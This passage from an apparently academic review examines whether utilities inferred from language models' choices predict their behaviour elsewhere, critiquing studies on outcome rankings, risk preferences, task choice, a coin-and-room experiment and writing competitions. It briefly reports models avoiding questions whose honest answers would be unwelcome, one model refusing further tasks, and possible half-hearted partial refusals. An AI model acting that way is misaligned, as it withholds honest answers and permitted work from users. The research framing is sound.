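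*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related card-sorting test. On the easy version, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found all six rules and repeated an outdated rule in at most 1% of their answers. Grok 4.1 Fast completed one rule on average and repeated outdated rules in 32% of its answers. Some newer models can therefore adjust their choices quickly when the feedback is clear. A single loss in the Iowa task is less clear feedback, because even the best deck sometimes loses. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated no outdated rules in the card-sorting test, although Gemini-2.5 hardly ever left a planet after a failure.

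A test of current models would need to report each deck separately and include a choice like the one between arms 2 and 3.

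## Whether inferred preferences predict what an agent does elsewhere

Even a test that separates value from frequency shows only what an agent chooses in that test. Evaluators infer an agent's utility to predict what it will do in situations they have not tried, so they have to check the inferred utility against behaviour in a new setting. More rounds of the same game are not enough, because the false utility fitted to the agent with a three-outcome memory in Task 1 would predict its next hundred rounds well but predict its choices poorly once it could read the odds.

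Recent studies of language models have tried several harder predictions. Almost all describe the options instead of making the model learn payoffs from draws, so the Iowa confound can't arise in its original form. But many have a similar problem, because another feature varies with the one the researchers wanted to measure.

### More choices of the same kind

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of written outcomes. Three groups of outcomes put a stated number of lives at stake, either people of some religion, people from some country, or animals of some species, such as 60 giant pandas. The fourth group consisted of policy proposals. They estimated each model's utility for every outcome from its choices on some of the pairs. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices on the held-back pairs on average, and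 at least 88.9% for every model and group.

The numbers of lives may explain part of this accuracy. A model that chose 1,000 lives over 60 regardless of species or nationality would be easy to predict. The policy proposals provide a partial check because they did not include a number of lives. The utilities predicted 92.1% of those choices, the lowest figure of the four groups but still high.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests whether models' choices meet the conditions for a utility function. Twelve models chose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single letter. Every model ranked an investment with a higher return and lower risk above one that was worse on both counts. When a model preferred investment A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

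The models did much worse when irrelevant features changed. When both letters stood for the same investment, nine of the twelve models gave one letter about 95% of the probability or more. Adding a third investment worse than both of the others also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. On the paper's index of this effect, where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

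Llama's choices respond weakly to everything, so its preferences were not necessarily steadier than Gemma's. By the paper's estimates, an extra percentage point of return changes the log odds of a choice by about 1.5 for Gemma and 0.04 for Llama. The useless third option therefore shifted preferences by the equivalent of roughly 2 percentage points of return for Gemma and roughly 4 for Llama. This conversion from averages is rough, but it suggests that an agent that chooses noisily can look consistent on such an index.

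For the seven open-weight models, the paper could measure the strength of a preference from logits, the scores a language model gives every possible word before it produces one. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B" determines the odds of producing one rather than the other, through the same exponential formula that turns values into choices in the models of the Iowa task.

The paper removes position bias by swapping the two investments and taking half the difference between the two gaps. Suppose an investment is better by 1 and the letter A adds 3. The gap is 1 + 3 = 4 when the better investment is A and −1 + 3 = 2 when it is B, so half the difference is (4 − 2) / 2 = 1.

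When an agent chooses the same option almost every time, reruns can't measure how strong its preference is, and reading its logits helps. But logits are the model's choice probabilities in another form, so they aren't independent evidence of what it values. Anything that distorts the choices distorts the logits equally.

From the choices or logits, the paper estimates how much each model dislikes risk. It gives an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, the value

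*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve estimates were positive, from about 0.003 to 0.011.

These payoffs were described, not learned from experience, but a standard deviation still implies a frequency of losses. If returns follow a bell curve, an investment with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation loses money 37% of the time. An agent that only wanted to lose as rarely as possible would choose the investment with the highest μ/σ. Starting from this investment, it would demand a third of a percentage point more return for each additional percentage point of standard deviation. An agent with β = 0.005, the estimate for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, would demand 2βσ/(1 − 2βμ) = 0.3/0.9, which is also a third.

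The two agents would disagree about options further away. If offered a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation, the first would switch because the chance of a loss falls to 31%, but the second would keep the original investment. Investments that the first agent considers equally good lie on a straight line, while the formula for *V* implies a curve. The paper finds roughly curved lines in the open-weight models it plots, which is some evidence against simple loss avoidance.

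The paper also tested its method on known preferences. It trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as an agent with a β of 0.0045 would, and another as an agent with a β of 0.0001 would, then estimated β from new pairs of investments. The estimates were 0.00456 and 0.000087. The paper reports that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its standard errors the targets are about three and a half and four standard errors from the estimates. The differences are too small to matter for most choices. The method can therefore recover a utility that generalises to new investments. The paper leaves open whether a preference measured this way would persist when a model reasons at length or chooses among things other than investments.

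### From free writing to chosen work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. They let models write about whatever they liked and used a language model to turn this writing into 20 questions that would call for similar answers. They then mixed these "leisure" questions with 180 real ones from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every category of real ones, often by a wide margin, so what models wrote about freely predicted which questions they would choose to answer.

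The options were described, so the frequency of losses could not mislead anyone, but the quality of the writing could. A language model wrote the leisure questions, and people wrote the others. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions, so a model that preferred polished prose, whatever the subject, would make many of the same choices. They acknowledge that features correlated with their labels may drive the preferences they found. Having a language model rewrite the Quora questions would help separate the effect of the subject from that of the writing quality.

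Their finding that models lean towards the shorter version of a tedious task has a similar weakness. The longer version had twice as many items, and the comparison with creative tasks kept output length constant. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words, and the creative ones included inventing metaphors.

But only the tedious tasks had answers that could be wrong. A model with a 1% chance of error on each temperature would convert 80 temperatures without a mistake 45% of the time, and 160 only 20% of the time. A model that disliked mistakes but not tedium would therefore also choose the shorter list. Copying one sentence many times would be a better test, because it is tedious but hard to get wrong.

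The models' preferences also changed with the activity. When they wrote freely, 84% of the essays were contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. When they had web access and could run programs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. An observer who had seen only the essays would not have predicted this. Pairs of models also ranked questions more similarly (median correlation 0.79) than types of paid work (correlations around 0.5 to 0.6).

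Models in the study strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They would choose such a question over an otherwise equal one only an estimated 14% of the time. If this comes from a general reluctance to give bad news, the same models should be less frank when they cannot choose the question. The study measures which questions they avoid, so it does not settle whether their answers would be less honest.

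### Coins and content

A price can show how strongly an agent prefers something, if the agent cares about what it pays. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked three Claude models hundreds of times what they would like to talk about. They then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room held letters about the model's own favourite topics. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After touring the rooms and previewing every letter, the model could move between rooms, read letters or wait.

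In free exploration, nothing had a price. In the other two conditions, a message announced a new rule after the agent had read four letters. Under the cost rule, the agent received 200 coins, and entering the favourite room cost 20 coins, the criticism room 2 and either of the other rooms 10. Under the reward rule, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins, the criticism room 20 and either of the other rooms 10. Each model played ten sessions per condition. The table shows the average share of letters that each model read in the favourite room.

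| Model | Free exploration | With costs | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

An agent that ignored the topics would read about 25% of its letters there. Stated interests therefore predicted the free choices of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but not those of Sonnet 3.7.

The coin payments were fixed and announced, so there were no rare losses to overlook. But payment varied with content, since the favourite room was always the worst deal and the criticism room always the best. Tagliabue and Dung also worry that agents received coins for entering a room, whether or not they read anything in it. Some agents went in and out of the criticism room just to collect coins, and Sonnet 3.7 ended its reward sessions with an average of 1,150. Tagliabue and Dung concede that such agents may simply have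 been choosing between higher-paying and lower-paying actions, with no conflict between coins and content.

They reply that pure coin collecting should have looked the same in every model. Sonnet 3.7 collected coins without signs of conflict, whereas Opus 4 wrote about the tension with its values and in one session refused to visit more rooms. These differences suggest that content mattered to some of the models, but the models may also have differed in how well they understood the rules. Opus 4 often misjudged how many coins it had left, and Sonnet 4 did not realise it could stay in a room and keep reading after paying once. A model that had not noticed how to exploit the coin rules would seem to care more about the letters than it did.

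The table also understates how much the rewards changed behaviour, because it includes the four letters that every agent read before any coins existed. Sonnet 4 read an average of 10.1 letters per reward session, 2.5 of them in its favourite room. If it chose its first four letters as it did in free exploration, about 2.2 of those came from that room, as did about 0.3 of the remaining six. By the same calculation, about 1.9 of Opus 4's last seven letters, or 27%, came from its favourite room. On these figures, the rewards almost eliminated Sonnet 4's preference and weakened Opus 4's.

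The cost condition is less informative. It shows little about how much an agent wanted to visit a room, because the agent had little apparent reason to save its coins. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have pushed visits to the favourite room towards zero, so even a share of 25% suggests a strong preference. But they acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for, and in 26 of the 28 cost sessions with a recorded final balance, the agent still had more than half of its 200 coins at the end.

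Paying for each letter read, and rotating the payments among the rooms so that the favourite was sometimes the best paid, would fix much of this. A coin collector would follow the payments, while an agent that cared about the letters would keep returning to the same topic. This is the same remedy as crossing value with frequency in the four arms.

### From choosing an outcome to working for it

A preference might also affect how well an agent works. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts under prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other from the bottom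 third. Three language models that could not see the outcomes then judged which text was better.

Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other differences between prompts. In the table, 50% means the difference had no effect on quality.

| Compared prompts | How often the first produced the better text |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome and dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit call for effort and no such call | 76.8% |
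| "World-class" writer and "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome and no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure comes from 8,400 pairs of texts, and its confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was small. The preferred outcome produced a reliable benefit in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the call for effort produced one in 25. The models could therefore write better, and the judges could detect the improvement.

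Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough. Pairs with a larger gap in utility did not produce a larger effect, and the models wrote no better even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

The models read what each outcome was and got no feedback on their texts, so the frequency confound cannot explain the result. The result for harmful outcomes is harder to interpret. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the result could reflect a trained reluctance to help rather than motivation by utility. The researchers removed outright refusals, but a half-hearted text could still be a partial refusal.

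An agent can also prefer an outcome without working harder for it. A translator who would rather support one charity than another may translate equally well for both. For a prize to increase a model's effort, the model would have to take the competition seriously, expect better writing to improve its chances, and let the prize affect its work. A model can respond to an explicit request for effort without meeting any of these conditions.

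Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports this where harm would require extra effort, but an agent that allocates medical supplies among countries could do harm just by choosing according to a bad ranking. They describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues that fits this distinction, in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Zhou and Ackerman also caution that they did not test the latest frontier models.

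### A misread utility or no general utility

When a prediction fails, the evaluator may have inferred the wrong utility, or the agent may have no general utility. In the first case, correcting the inference should make the prediction accurate. For example, the agent with a three-outcome memory makes choices in Task 1 that agree with its choices from written odds once the evaluator accounts for its memory. In the second case, the agent's choices may be consistent within each setting, but no single utility will fit them all.

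The coin experiment could easily have produced a wrong estimate of the agents' preferences, since it never separated payment from content. That kind of error is a less convincing explanation for the writing competition's results, because Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted held-out choices very well, and errors in the ranking could hardly hide a strong effect on effort. At least for these models, the evidence suggests that the ranking governs some choices but is not a general motive.

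Abels and colleagues provide evidence for misreading in a different case. They had language models play three social dilemmas, games in which players' own interests conflict with the group's, and take 15 established tests of preferences. For each game, they fitted the choices with a utility function covering the agent's own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They estimated it together with the agent's other tendencies, such as planning only one step ahead, repeating its last action, or occasionally choosing without regard to value.

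The preferences inferred from the 15 tests did not consistently predict how the agents played the games, but a model fitted to one game helped somewhat to predict play in the others. This suggests that the agents had some general tendencies that the tests missed, perhaps because many such tests isolate one motive at a time, while the games make several motives compete.

The games last several rounds, so an agent can respond to what its partner has done, and its behaviour depends partly on what it expects the partner to do. This creates another confound similar to the one in the Iowa task. Abels and colleagues note that an agent may cooperate because it cares about its partner, because it hopes for something in return, or because it has misjudged its partner. An observer who infers the agent's utility without accounting for these expectations could mistake a wrong belief for generosity.

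The agents also played under instructions to adopt one of 24 sets of priorities. An agent told to care about the environment may do so in every game because it always has that instruction. The success across games may therefore show that models follow such instructions consistently, rather than that they have general preferences of their own. This does not explain why the tests predicted less well, since the agents took those tests under the same kinds of instructions.

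Researchers disagree about whether models have stable preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that they do, and found that more capable models were less likely to choose in cycles. For the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 when they excluded models with a strong position bias. For paid work, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which was not statistically significant. *AI Revealed Preferences* also cites *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which found only moderate internal coherence.

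In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a human questionnaire about well-being, with total scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 in the plain version and 204 when it had to put each reply in a code block. Within each version its totals varied by only about 5 points, even though a separate copy of the model answered each question. Consistent answers in one setting therefore do not guarantee that we can predict the model's answers in another.

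*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* cites studies showing that people's attitudes to risk also differ between areas of life, yet few would conclude that people have no preferences. An agent can have real preferences that apply only to certain kinds of choices. An evaluator who finds such a preference would need to know which choices it covers, and the studies so far have established few of those limits. They have also mostly used described options, so it is largely untested whether a utility inferred from payoffs the agent learned from experience would carry over to other settings.
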